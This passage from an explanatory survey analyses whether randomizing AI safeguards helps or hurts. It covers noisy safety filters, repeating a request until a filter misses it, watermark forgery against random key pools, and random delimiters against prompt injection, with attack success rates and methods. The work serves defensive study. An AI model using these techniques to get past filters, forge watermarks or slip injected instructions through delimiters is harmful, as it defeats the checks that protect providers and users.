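| Noise on a fixed secret | f(x, s) + eₜ, with new noise eₜ each time | More about the true response |
| Input-fixed perturbation | f(x, s) + e(x), with noise that depends only on the input | Nothing |
| Per-instance randomization | f(x, sₜ), with a new secret sₜ each time | A response made with a different secret |

If the secret stays fixed and only the noise changes, the customer might see scores of 27, then 34, then 31. The average of many such scores approaches 30, for the same reason that averaging revealed the offset in the machine's printed numbers.

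If the perturbation is fixed for each input, the customer might see 34 every time. Averaging a thousand repetitions would still give 34, so the customer couldn't learn from them that the true score is 30.

Per-instance randomization works differently because it changes the secret itself. If the provider draws each secret independently, then

P(sₙ₊₁ = k | s₁, …, sₙ) = P(sₙ₊₁ = k)

for every possible secret k. Even an outsider who knew all the earlier secrets would be no better at guessing the next one. The provider's method of drawing secrets stays constant, and an outsider may learn it, but this does little harm if there are enough possible secrets. With a list of only 20, a random guess is right 5% of the time.

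### Noise that attackers can remove

A filter that shows only a yes-or-no verdict can add noise by sometimes giving the wrong verdict, but as Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed, this only makes copying slower. If an attacker can copy a classifier with q queries when there is no noise, and the noisy verdict on every input is right more than half the time, the attacker needs at most about

8q × ln(q/δ) / (1 − 2ρ)²

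queries, where ρ is the highest error rate on any input and δ is a small allowed chance of failure. For a q of 900 and a δ of 5%, this comes to about 110,000 queries at 10% noise and 1.8 million at 40%. The bound is generous, since their actual attack at 40% noise took only about a fiftieth as many. The provider cannot simply add more noise, because at 50% the verdict is a coin flip.

Noise can still greatly increase the number of queries some attacks need. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021), which proposes a noise defense, accepts that averaging works in theory but calls the number of repeated queries impractical. In the attack it considers, the attacker makes tiny changes to an input and measures how the score changes. If the change in score is a hundredth of the size of the noise, the attacker needs about 10,000 repetitions just to reduce the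 typical error to the size of that change, and one attack requires many such measurements. Noise therefore protects small differences in score much better than a plain verdict.

Adding noise can also backfire. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) tested adding noise to the explanations some services give of which features influenced a verdict. Noise that changed with every query helped attackers copy the model, because their surrogate models trained on more varied examples. Very strong noise, whether changing or fixed, could prevent copying, but it degraded the explanations more than it hindered the copying.

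### Different questions with the same answer

The Australian Bureau of Statistics used an input-fixed perturbation to protect census data. Its online tool, TableBuilder, lets people count residents with chosen characteristics and adds a small random number to each count. If two queries match exactly the same people, the tool adds the same number to both counts, so an analyst gains nothing by repeating or rewording a query.

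Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, found a way around this by using different queries that should add up to the same total. For example, the counts of men and women in a suburb should add up to the same number as the counts of its age groups, but each count has its own noise. Averaging enough of these totals cancels out the noise.

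For ethical reasons, they tested the attack on made-up data rather than the census data. With noise of at most two in either direction, they recovered the exact counts for more than 100 values of one characteristic, using 400 queries per value. They also recovered small counts that the system had replaced with zero. They conclude that the noise should grow with the number of queries, which would make the answers less useful to honest analysts.

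Language offers even more ways to ask for the same thing. If a filter's noise depends on the exact wording, a customer who asks about slug pellets in a hundred ways gets a hundred different draws of noise. To prevent this, the provider would have to give all these wordings the same noise, which requires software that can recognize that they mean the same thing.

### Trying again until it works

Some attackers have no interest in learning the safeguard and only want one forbidden answer. For them, randomness offers another chance each time. If a randomized filter misses a harmful request with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one miss in N tries is

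1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The table shows the result when the filter misses the request 5% of the time.

| Tries | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

A deterministic filter always gives the same verdict on the same input. If it misses 5% of harmful requests, an attacker who picks one harmful request at random and sends it 50 times still has only a 5% chance of success. Both filters have the same error rate in a test that tries each request once, but they offer very different protection against an attacker who repeats a request.

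The calculation also applies to per-instance randomization when there are few possible secrets. If an attack works whenever the attacker correctly guesses which of 20 secrets is in use, one guess on each of 50 instances has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. With a random 128-bit secret, all 50 guesses will almost certainly fail.

Real miss rates vary from request to request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and sampling temperatures (which control how random the output is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different decisions across runs (refuse, partially comply or fully comply). This variation came mainly from the ordinary randomness of text generation, not from a deliberate defense, though some of it came from the model that graded the answers.

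The other 72% to 82% of prompts got the same decision every time. Decisions varied most where the rule was unclear. For 89% of the requests about copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 decisions agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm varied that much. Repeating a request therefore helps an attacker most when the request is borderline, and a miss rate averaged over all requests can overstate the danger for the clearest ones.

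The attempts may also not be fully independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested whether a small open model would obey an instruction hidden in a text it had to summarize. Attempts were close to independent, and the most effective type of attack worked about half the time. The paper estimates that at least one of ten such attacks would succeed 99.6% of the time, but only 93.6% if the attacker kept resending one prompt. Even the lower figure leaves little protection, although it comes from a small sample.

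### The case against randomness

The main argument of *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) depends on the same calculation. The paper calls the problem the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it.

Lucas and colleagues tested this with randomized smoothing, a defense against pictures subtly altered to fool an image classifier. The defense adds random noise to many copies of a picture, then takes a majority vote of the labels the classifier gives them. They compared the usual version, which draws new noise each time, with one that reuses the same noise patterns. To calculate how often the random version would make a mistake, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture. The more attempts an attacker had, the further the random version's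 accuracy fell below the fixed version's, even with the 100 copies per vote that the defense's designers had recommended.

This experiment shows that randomness has a cost, but a defense might still need it to work at all. The researchers therefore made fixed versions of three randomized defenses and attacked them with full knowledge of the models:

- For randomized smoothing, the fixed and random versions did equally well once each vote used about five copies.
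- For a defense that adds noise and then nudges the picture toward more typical ones, the two versions were nearly identical.
- For DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with an image generator, the fixed version classified 67% of attacked pictures correctly and the random version 88%.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that the defenses get their strength from other features, such as voting or noise removal. The DiffPure result only partly supports this, because fixing the noise raised the failure rate from 12% to 33%. However, DiffPure did as well cycling through just three noise patterns as it did with random noise. A little variation may therefore provide most of the benefit, and an attacker who kept resending the same picture would get only three different chances.

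They also object that randomness makes a defense harder to test. Many attacks work by following small changes in a model's output, and randomness can hide these changes without making the model more robust. A tester may then mistake a weak defense for a strong one. With a deterministic defense, the tester can exhaustively search a small region of possible inputs to check whether the usual attacks have missed anything.

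Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness whenever possible, in both deployment and testing. They advise developers who use it anyway to also test a deterministic version. But they acknowledge that fixing the noise in randomized smoothing invalidates its mathematical guarantee, and that earlier work found randomness useful against attackers who can only send queries. An outsider attacking a hosted safety classifier can only send queries, so the advice may apply less strongly there.

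A deterministic filter also protects only against repeating an identical request. If an attacker rewrites a request 50 times and each version has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 92%. And if someone finds a request that a deterministic filter misses, they can post it online, and it will work for every customer until the provider fixes the filter. With a randomized filter, each customer might have to send it several times.

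Those extra tries are easier to notice. At a miss rate of 5%, the filter blocks an attacker 19 times on average before the first success, while ordinary customers rarely see a block. A provider that watches for repeated blocks can therefore remove much of the advantage that randomness gives a persistent attacker, unless the attacker spreads the tries over many accounts.

### Attackers who expect randomness

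Random verdicts can also help an attacker learn the safeguard. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) simulated attacks on a classifier made of 50 simple models, each using half of an input's features. The classifier's probability of accepting an input was the share of models that labeled it legitimate. If 80% of them did, it accepted the input 80% of the time.

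They ran the simulation on five datasets, including features of phishing websites and handwritten digits. Randomness reduced the success of attacks by 22.9% on average when the attacker believed every verdict. They then simulated an attacker who sent each test input five times and trusted it only if the classifier accepted it every time. Success rose by 16.7%, to within 5.1% of the rate against a similar classifier without randomness.

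Consistency across repeated queries shows how confident the classifier is. An input with a 95% chance of acceptance passes all five times 77% of the time, while one with a 50% chance does so only 3% of the time. An ordinary majority vote would accept both an input with 55% support and one with 95% support, so its verdict would not distinguish them. Because this classifier randomized its verdicts in proportion to its confidence, an attacker who repeated queries could learn more than a fixed verdict would have revealed.

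*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) considers and rejects a randomized version of its defense. The defense protects image classifiers that report scores. An attacker typically alters a picture slightly, checks whether the score moved in the desired direction, and repeats. Dashed Line Defense changes the reported scores so that a step toward success sometimes looks like a step away from it. The randomized version distorts each score in a random direction, while in the deterministic version the direction depends on the score itself.

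Under four kinds of attack on one classifier, both versions still classified about 61% to 72% of pictures correctly, and their accuracy never differed by much more than two percentage points. None of these attacks exploited repeated queries. An attacker who resends the same picture to the random version will soon see both possible scores and can tell which is which.

Fu and colleagues calculate that an attacker needs five queries on average to see both scores with a fair coin. The correct average is three, because the first query reveals one score and seeing the other takes two more on average. This correction slightly strengthens their case for the deterministic version. They also argue that giving different outputs for the same input is undesirable in any case. Neither version protects a safeguard that outputs only its verdicts, because the defense never changes the classifier's final decision.

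### Accepting the same errors every time

*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) makes the most direct case for input-fixed perturbation. People can copy a classifier by training a surrogate on its probabilities, such as 92% dog, 5% cat and 3% ship. To prevent this, the method changes the probabilities in ways that should mislead a surrogate but never changes the most likely answer.

In one test on pictures from 100 categories, a surrogate's accuracy fell from 47% to 30%, while the original classifier's accuracy did not change. But a surrogate trained only on the classifier's top answers still reached 47%, so the protection depends on the attacker using the probabilities. It would not help a chat product's safety filter, which shows customers only whether it blocked something.

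Ullah and Khojasteh argue that if a defense adds new randomness to each query, attackers can undo it by repeating queries and combining the responses. Their method gives the same changed probabilities each time a query is repeated, so repetition adds no information. They leave open whether an attacker could estimate the changes in some other way and subtract them.

They also describe two optional settings that give up some accuracy to keep attackers less certain. One sets a minimum strength for the changes, even if this alters the top answer for a few pictures. In the same test, it lowered the classifier's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. The other applies the full change to a randomly chosen share of inputs. With a share of 10%, the classifier's accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and the accuracy of a surrogate trained on its top answers fell from 47% to 38.5%.

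The random choice is made once for each input, so a picture that gets a wrong answer will always get the same wrong answer. Surrogates learn these errors instead of averaging them away. Ullah and Khojasteh say that persistent errors are arguably preferable to answers that change between queries, and that an attacker would need the unprotected classifier to identify the errors.

That is too optimistic for errors that people can recognize themselves. Anyone can see that "ship" is the wrong label for a picture of a dog, and a customer who receives instructions for poisoning a dog knows that the filter has made a mistake. If the error is fixed for that input, the same request will keep working. Such errors may be acceptable when the goal is to protect a classifier's probabilities, but they are much less acceptable in a filter that is supposed to block dangerous requests.

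### What a provider can change

Drawing a new secret for each instance avoids the problem of averaging, but only if the secret can be arbitrary. Watermark keys can be, and so can delimiters, the marks that separate trusted instructions from other text. Rules have to make sense, so a provider has much less freedom to vary them.

| Safeguard | What can vary at random | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
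| Watermark | The key | A way for the detector to find the right key |
| Canary for detecting leaks | The string | Nothing, if the provider's software knows the current string |
| Delimiter | The mark | Its meaning to the model |
| System prompt | The wording and order | The rules, products and exceptions |
| Safety classifier | The weights and some borderline verdicts | Verdicts on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests |

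Rewording the garden shop's system prompt for every visitor would have the same weakness as replacing it with a soft prompt, because the assistant would still have to recommend the same slug pellets.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues examined a similar limit with classifiers, for a defense that draws a new linear classifier for every query from a distribution around a fixed average. In its designers' tests on 15 datasets, the defense typically multiplied the error of attackers' copies by about ten. It also defeated the most efficient query methods, which concentrate on inputs near the boundary, where the drawn classifiers disagree about half the time.

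But every classifier in the distribution has to be accurate, so they all resemble the average one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recovered this average by querying random inputs and combining the answers. A rough copy took up to 10,000 queries (roughly $1 at the prices they used), and one 100 times more precise took about 10 million (roughly $1,000). The defense made copying much more expensive, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues still considered this kind of randomization the most promising approach. However, past answers remained useful to an attacker, whereas an independent key would have made them useless.

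Replacing one accurate filter with another changes few verdicts. If two filters each give the right verdict on 99% of requests, they can disagree on at most 2%, so someone who has learned one filter already knows at least 98% of the other's verdicts. Drawing a new filter can still hide the small gaps an attacker is looking for, because a request that gets past one filter may not get past the next.

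However, choosing filters at random lets an attacker succeed by repeating a request. Suppose a provider has ten filters, picks one at random for each request, and only one of the ten misses a certain harmful request. The request gets through 10% of the time, so an attacker who sends it 50 times has a 99.5% chance of success. If the provider instead ran all ten filters and blocked whatever any of them flagged, the request would never get through. This would take about ten times as much computation and increase false refusals. If each filter wrongly blocked 0.05% of harmless requests, the ten together could block up to 0.5%.

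## Tests of per-instance randomization

Researchers have used watermark keys and delimiters to test per-instance randomization because both are easy to replace at random. Some defenses pick from a short list of secrets, and others create a new one every time.

### One watermark key out of several

Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, propose a defense against people who study a provider's marked outputs and then forge the watermark. The provider keeps a pool of secret keys and marks each answer with one key picked at random. To check a text, the provider tests it against every key. If no key matches, the text probably came from somewhere else. If exactly one matches, the provider accepts the text as genuine, and if two or more match, it rejects the text as a likely forgery.

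The rule is meant to catch forgers who have collected thousands of answers without knowing which key marked each one. Their collection contains a mixture of watermarks, and so does a forgery modeled on it. A forger can always improve the odds against a single key by imitating the watermark more strongly, but when there are several keys, a stronger imitation is also more likely to match a second key and expose the forgery.

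Testing several keys gives unmarked text more chances to match one by accident, so each test has to be stricter. If the provider accepts a total false-alarm rate of A over r independent tests, each test can have a rate of

α = 1 − (1 − A)^(1/r)

With four keys and a total false-positive rate of 1%, α, the rate for each key, is about 0.25%. The z-score required to flag a text, which measures its excess of green tokens, therefore rises from 2.33 to 2.81.

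### A limit that does not depend on sample size

Suppose a forged text matches each key with the same probability p, and the matches are independent of each other. The chance that one particular key matches and the others don't is p(1 − p)^(r−1). Any of the r keys could be the one that matches, so

P(exactly one match) = r p (1 − p)^(r−1)

A forger can raise or lower p by imitating the watermark more or less strongly. The slope of this formula is r(1 − p)^(r−2)(1 − rp), which is positive until p reaches 1/r and negative after that. The forger's best choice is therefore p = 1/r, which gives

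P(exactly one match) ≤ (1 − 1/r)^(r−1)

| Keys in the pool | Highest chance that a forgery passes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 0.37 |

The last value is 1/e. The limit levels off there instead of falling to zero, so it does not guarantee that a large pool will stop forgery. The limit is still useful because, as long as the assumptions hold, it does not depend on how many answers the forger has collected. The third premise, that information accumulates over many outputs, then no longer helps the attacker.

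The argument depends on both assumptions, because equal probabilities are not enough without independence. If a forger sorted the answers by key and based each forgery on one randomly chosen group, each of four keys would match about a quarter of the forgeries. The probabilities would be equal, but every forgery would match exactly one key and pass. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that hiding which key marked which answer guarantees neither assumption, and that their measurements do not establish independence.

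With two keys, forgeries succeeded 51%, 53% and 56% of the time in three of the tests, slightly above the 50% limit. Chance may explain these differences, but they are a reason not to treat the limit as a guarantee.

### Forgery with four keys

In the experiments, a forgery succeeded if the text was harmful and the provider's detector accepted it. The forgers used 10,000 watermarked answers in the main tests and tried two methods. The first, which the paper calls averaging, estimates which words the watermark favors, as in the 2024 attack by Jovanović and colleagues. The second, distillation, trains the forger's own model to produce the watermark.

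Averaging succeeded 64% to 87% of the time with one key and 15% to 26% with four. Distillation's success rate fell further, from 74% to 1% on one set of harmful prompts and from 82% to 6% on another. The paper's abstract describes a drop from as high as 87% to as low as 1%, but the 87% comes from averaging and the 1% from distillation.

To find out how much the exactly-one rule contributed, the researchers also tried a detector that accepted a text if any key matched.

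| Attack and prompt set | One key | Four keys, any match accepted | Four keys, exactly one match required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, AdvBench | 75% | 51% | 21% |
| Averaging, RealHarmfulQ | 73% | 45% | 18% |
| Distillation, AdvBench | 82% | 54% | 6% |
| Distillation, RealHarmfulQ | 74% | 48% | 1% |

Random selection helps even without the rule, probably because each key's pattern is weaker in a mixture and the threshold is higher. But the rule accounts for at least about half of the improvement. Most of the distilled forgeries that matched any key matched more than one.

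A forger can also publish several texts and hope that one passes. In the first row, 21% of forgeries passed by matching exactly one key, and another 30% were exposed by matching two or more. With ten independent forgeries, the chance that at least one passes is 91%, but the chance that at least one is exposed is 97%. The forger cannot tell in advance which will pass, because the detector is private. As Aremu and colleagues point out, one exposed forgery casts doubt on everything else from the same source. With a single key, a failed forgery looks like unmarked text, so the provider learns nothing from it.

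A smaller experiment used Tree-Ring, the image watermark that averaging had defeated completely. With one key, every forgery passed. With four keys, 45% passed when the forger averaged five images, but only 2% passed when the forger averaged 200 or more. Averaging usually works better with more images, but here it worked worse because a small collection can easily contain more images from one key than from the others, while a large one contains an even mix. The forgeries based on five images were also visibly poor.

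### Sorting the answers by key

The defense is much weaker if the forger can separate the answers by key. In one test, Aremu and colleagues gave the forger examples labeled with the key that had marked them. The forger trained a classifier on these, used it to sort 10,000 new answers, and imitated only the largest group. With 100 labeled examples per key, the classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and 6% of forgeries succeeded. With 5,000 per key, the classifier was right 92% of the time and 65% of forgeries succeeded.

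An outsider would not normally have such labels, so the forger had an advantage in this test. In a second test, the forger had no labels and had to group the answers by patterns in their wording, knowing only which type of watermark the provider used and how many keys there were. The table shows how often forgery succeeded in this second test against Unigram, whose green list never changes, and SelfHash, whose list depends on nearby words.

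| Marked answers per key | Unigram | SelfHash |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 2% |
| 500 | 45% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 35% |
| 5,000 | 62% | 38% |

The 62% forgery success rate against Unigram is close to the 64% to 77% that the same team measured with a single key, so sorting the answers undid most of the defense. It is also above the 42% limit for four keys, which does not apply once a forger can tell the keys apart. SelfHash resisted forgery better, although the forger's success rate reached 45% in a variant where the forger did not know the number of keys. SelfHash forgeries almost never succeeded with 5,000 answers per key when the forger did not know the type of watermark either, but by Kerckhoffs's principle, a provider should not rely on keeping the type secret.

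In this table, success rises with the number of answers, so the third premise holds again. The four keys in the pool are still fixed secrets, and each marks about a quarter of the provider's output, so someone with 20,000 answers has about 5,000 from each key.

### What extra keys cost

The detector recognized all of the genuine text in the tests with one key, but missed 3% with four keys. Most of these misses probably come from the stricter threshold. Some may come from a second key matching by chance, which should happen to about 0.75% of genuine texts if the tests are independent. For images, the detector missed 1% to 2%.

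Honest customers can also break the exactly-one rule. For example, someone might paste two replies from the garden shop's assistant into one leaflet. With four keys, the replies have a three-in-four chance of carrying different marks, and the detector may find both. Aremu and colleagues therefore recommend that a provider send such texts for review instead of calling them forgeries.

The provider also has to store every key securely and test each text against all of them. It can't discard old keys after replacing them, because it still needs them to recognize older content. Each test takes microseconds for text but longer for Tree-Ring, whose detector has to run the image generator in reverse.

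The threshold rises slowly as the list grows. With a million keys and a total false-alarm rate of 1%, a text would need a z-score of about 5.6, compared with 2.33 for a single key. The z-score grows with the square root of a text's length, so the text would have to be about six times as long to reach that score. A provider that gave every answer its own key would therefore have trouble detecting short texts.

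More keys can also make a watermark easier to remove. Each key favors different words, so when an attacker combines many answers to the same prompt, these biases tend to cancel out and leave the model's ordinary word choice. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) tested this on Llama 2, with a detector that accepted a match with any key. Using three keys instead of one reduced successful forgery from 91% to 13%, and using more than seven reduced it almost to zero. But removal succeeded 36% of the time with three keys and more than 97% with over seven.

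Aremu and colleagues found that paraphrasing removed the watermark about equally often with one key and with four, but they do not report testing removal by aggregating many outputs. Since their provider also changes keys between answers, that attack may well work against it. More keys help a company that mainly fears being blamed for text it did not generate, but may hurt a teacher who wants to detect AI-written essays. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* suggests limiting how fast each user can send queries, which would hinder both forgery and removal.

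Random keys give no protection against someone who reuses a single genuine output. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 changed a few words in marked answers to make them false or reverse their meaning, and 94% still passed the detector. The edited text keeps its original mark, so using more keys does not help. Aremu and colleagues say that their defense does not cover this attack or forgeries made from a single marked image.

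They also assume that the detector is private. When attackers in the 2024 study could see a detector's scores, they produced forgeries that passed 85% to 98% of the time. To prevent this, the study proposes adding noise to the scores. A secret key and the text determine the noise, so the same text always gets the same noise.

### Choosing delimiters from a list

Random delimiters are meant to stop prompt injection. Suppose the garden shop's assistant summarizes customer reviews, and one review contains an instruction to recommend a rival's pellets. The shop's software can put delimiters around each review and tell the model to treat everything between them as text to summarize, not as instructions.

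In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) found that fixed delimiters, together with a warning, cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo by about half, from roughly 60%. They did not recommend relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learned the system prompt could imitate them and make the protected text appear to end early.

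Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, tried to prevent this with polymorphic prompts, which change their structure from one request to the next. They had a language model generate variations on the best delimiters and kept 84 pairs that performed well. The software picks one pair at random for each request. Long delimiters with clear labels such as "BEGIN" worked best, while emoji delimiters were weaker.

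If an attacker knows all n pairs and guesses one, the chance of success is

P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × q

where q is the average chance that the attack works despite a wrong guess. For 84 pairs and a q of 5%, P is 6.1%. With an unlimited number of pairs it would still be 5%, so beyond a certain point the provider gains more from clearer delimiters than from a longer list. An attacker who can keep trying also has a 45% chance of guessing the right pair at least once in 50 requests.

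The researchers tested the defense with 1,200 attack texts, each sent five times to four models. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3 70B. Some kinds of attack succeeded more often than these averages. For example, attacks that asked the Llama model to play a role succeeded 33% of the time.

In another test on GPT-3.5, Wang and colleagues kept the list of delimiters the same and compared five ways of explaining them in the system prompt. The attack success rate ranged from 21% to 95% depending on the wording, so a random delimiter evidently does little if the system prompt explains it poorly.

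*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states this dependence as a theorem about marks placed on untrusted text. If the marking is reversible, meaning that different texts stay different once marked, then some possible model reacts to the marked text exactly as another model reacts to the unmarked text. Marking therefore cannot be guaranteed to protect every model. It does protect a model that never obeys marked text, but examining the marks cannot establish that a model behaves this way.

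### A new delimiter for every request

Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, replaced the list with delimiters that the software generates for each request. Each contains 24 hexadecimal digits, which allows about 8 × 10²⁸ possibilities, so a guess is practically never right. They compared the new delimiters with the old list on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated one test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

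| Model and attack | Runs per version | Success with the list | Success with new delimiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, disguised spelling and urgency | 100 | 88% | 38% |
| Llama, misleading context | 100 | 9% | 0% |
| Llama, instruction split into parts | 30 | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek, disguised spelling and urgency | 100 | 45% | 38% |

The first result is too large to be due to chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 80% to 93% for the list and 29% to 48% for the new delimiters. On DeepSeek the intervals overlap, so the test does not show that the new delimiters helped. Dorzhiev and Liu suggest that the benefit is greater for models that are more vulnerable to begin with, but two models are too few to establish this.

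Novelty probably did not cause the improvement on Llama. The attack texts were fixed in advance, and in the tests with 100 runs no answer revealed a delimiter, so the attacker had nothing to reuse. By the formula above, replacing 84 delimiters with an unlimited supply should reduce the success rate by at most 1.2 percentage points, but the measured reduction was 50 points.

The form of the delimiters is a more likely explanation. The new delimiters are all long and clearly labeled, the style that had worked best in 2025, while the old list contained many styles. The experiment changed both form and novelty at once. A third version, with one fixed delimiter in the new style, would have separated the two effects.

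The change has little effect on answer quality or speed. On 100 harmless requests, a language model graded the answers as highly with the new delimiters as without any. The paper gives the added delay as 2.7 microseconds, although its reported timings differ by 2.7 milliseconds. Either delay is negligible next to the half second or more that a model typically takes to answer.

### Whether a leaked delimiter helps an attacker

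The main argument for new delimiters is that a leaked one soon becomes useless. The evidence on whether they also prevent leaks is mixed. One type of attack made the model reveal delimiters from the old list in 14 of 30 runs, but never the new ones. When the attack was a direct request to repeat the delimiters, the model did so in all 30 runs with both the old and the new ones. Dorzhiev and Liu conclude that preventing this would require a separate filter on the model's answers.

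They confirmed that the new delimiters never repeated, while those from the old list did, and inferred that a leaked new delimiter would be useless to an attacker. That inference is sound, because a delimiter that never repeats cannot match a later request. But they did not report testing whether an attacker could use a leaked delimiter in a later request. Without such a test on delimiters from the old list, we don't know how many successful attacks the change prevents.

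The list may also have been less vulnerable to leaks than the argument implies. It was already public, so an attacker learned nothing new from a leaked delimiter, and the next request had only a 1 in 84 chance of using the same one. If the list had been secret and every request had leaked one delimiter, an outsider would have needed about 420 requests on average to collect all 84, and any single guess would still have had only a 1 in 84 chance of being right.

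*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing how much an attacker gains by knowing the secret. It studied agents that browse the web. Software labels each button on a page so that the model can say which one to click. Many agents number the buttons in order, and an attacker can imitate those labels in a product review to trick the model into choosing the wrong button. The researchers replaced the numbers with random labels and tested attackers who made no guess, a wrong guess or a correct guess.

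| Data and attacker's knowledge | Attack success across six models |
|---|---|
| Web page, ordinary numbers | 33–100% |
| Web page, random labels, no guess or a wrong guess | 0% |
| Web page, random labels, correct guess | 60–100% |
| Structured data, ordinary field names | 31–43% |
| Structured data, random suffixes, no guess or a wrong guess | 0–3% |
| Structured data, random suffixes, correct guess | 0–3% |

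On web pages, the protection depended entirely on keeping the labels secret. For four of the six models, guessing the random label correctly worked better than imitating the ordinary numbers had. Perhaps the models treated a random label as evidence that the text was genuine.

The second half of the table covers structured data, such as email records, in which the software added a random suffix to each field's name. Attacks almost always failed even when the attacker knew the suffix, so keeping it secret cannot explain most of the protection. The unusual field names or the added instruction to trust only fields with the right suffix may have been enough. The researchers could easily have credited the randomness if they had not tested attacks that used the correct suffix.

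Complete agents benefited less. In simulated tasks such as banking and email, random suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks on an agent using GPT-5.2 from 49% to 29%, while the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in an account history. The agent included the entry in its total even though the entry had the wrong suffix.

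Using a new delimiter for each request limits only the damage from leaking the delimiter. If the garden shop's assistant repeats part of its system prompt, it may reveal both the delimiter and the word that gives staff a discount. The next request will use a different delimiter, but the discount word will still work until the shop changes it.

### New secrets that depend on an old one

Even a secret that changes with every request may depend on a fixed one. Dorzhiev and Liu's software calculates each delimiter from the time, a session number and a random number. Someone who could read all three in the shop's logs could work out the delimiter. The researchers therefore recommend adding a fixed secret key to the calculation.

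*Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for a watermark that hides a message, such as a user's ID, in an AI-generated image. The software encrypts each message with a master key and a new nonce, a random number meant to be used once. The image also carries the nonce in encoded form, so the detector can read it instead of trying a long list of keys. This addresses the problem Gesny and Giboulot raised about checking images when keys change.

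The nonce has 64 bits, so if the provider generated a billion images, the chance that any two shared a nonce would be less than 3%. An earlier scheme, T2SMark, also creates a new key for each image, but the key has only 16 bits. An attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities, so drawing a new key each time does not protect the message.

The nonce makes identical messages look different, but it does not keep them secret. An outsider who compares two images can learn how their nonces are related. Secrecy depends on the 256-bit master key, which is the same for every image. If the cipher is sound, an attacker would have to search about 10⁷⁷ possibilities to find that key, however many images they collected.

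The proof covers only the secrecy of the message. It does not rule out the forgery Gesny and Giboulot described, in which an attacker copies an encrypted message.
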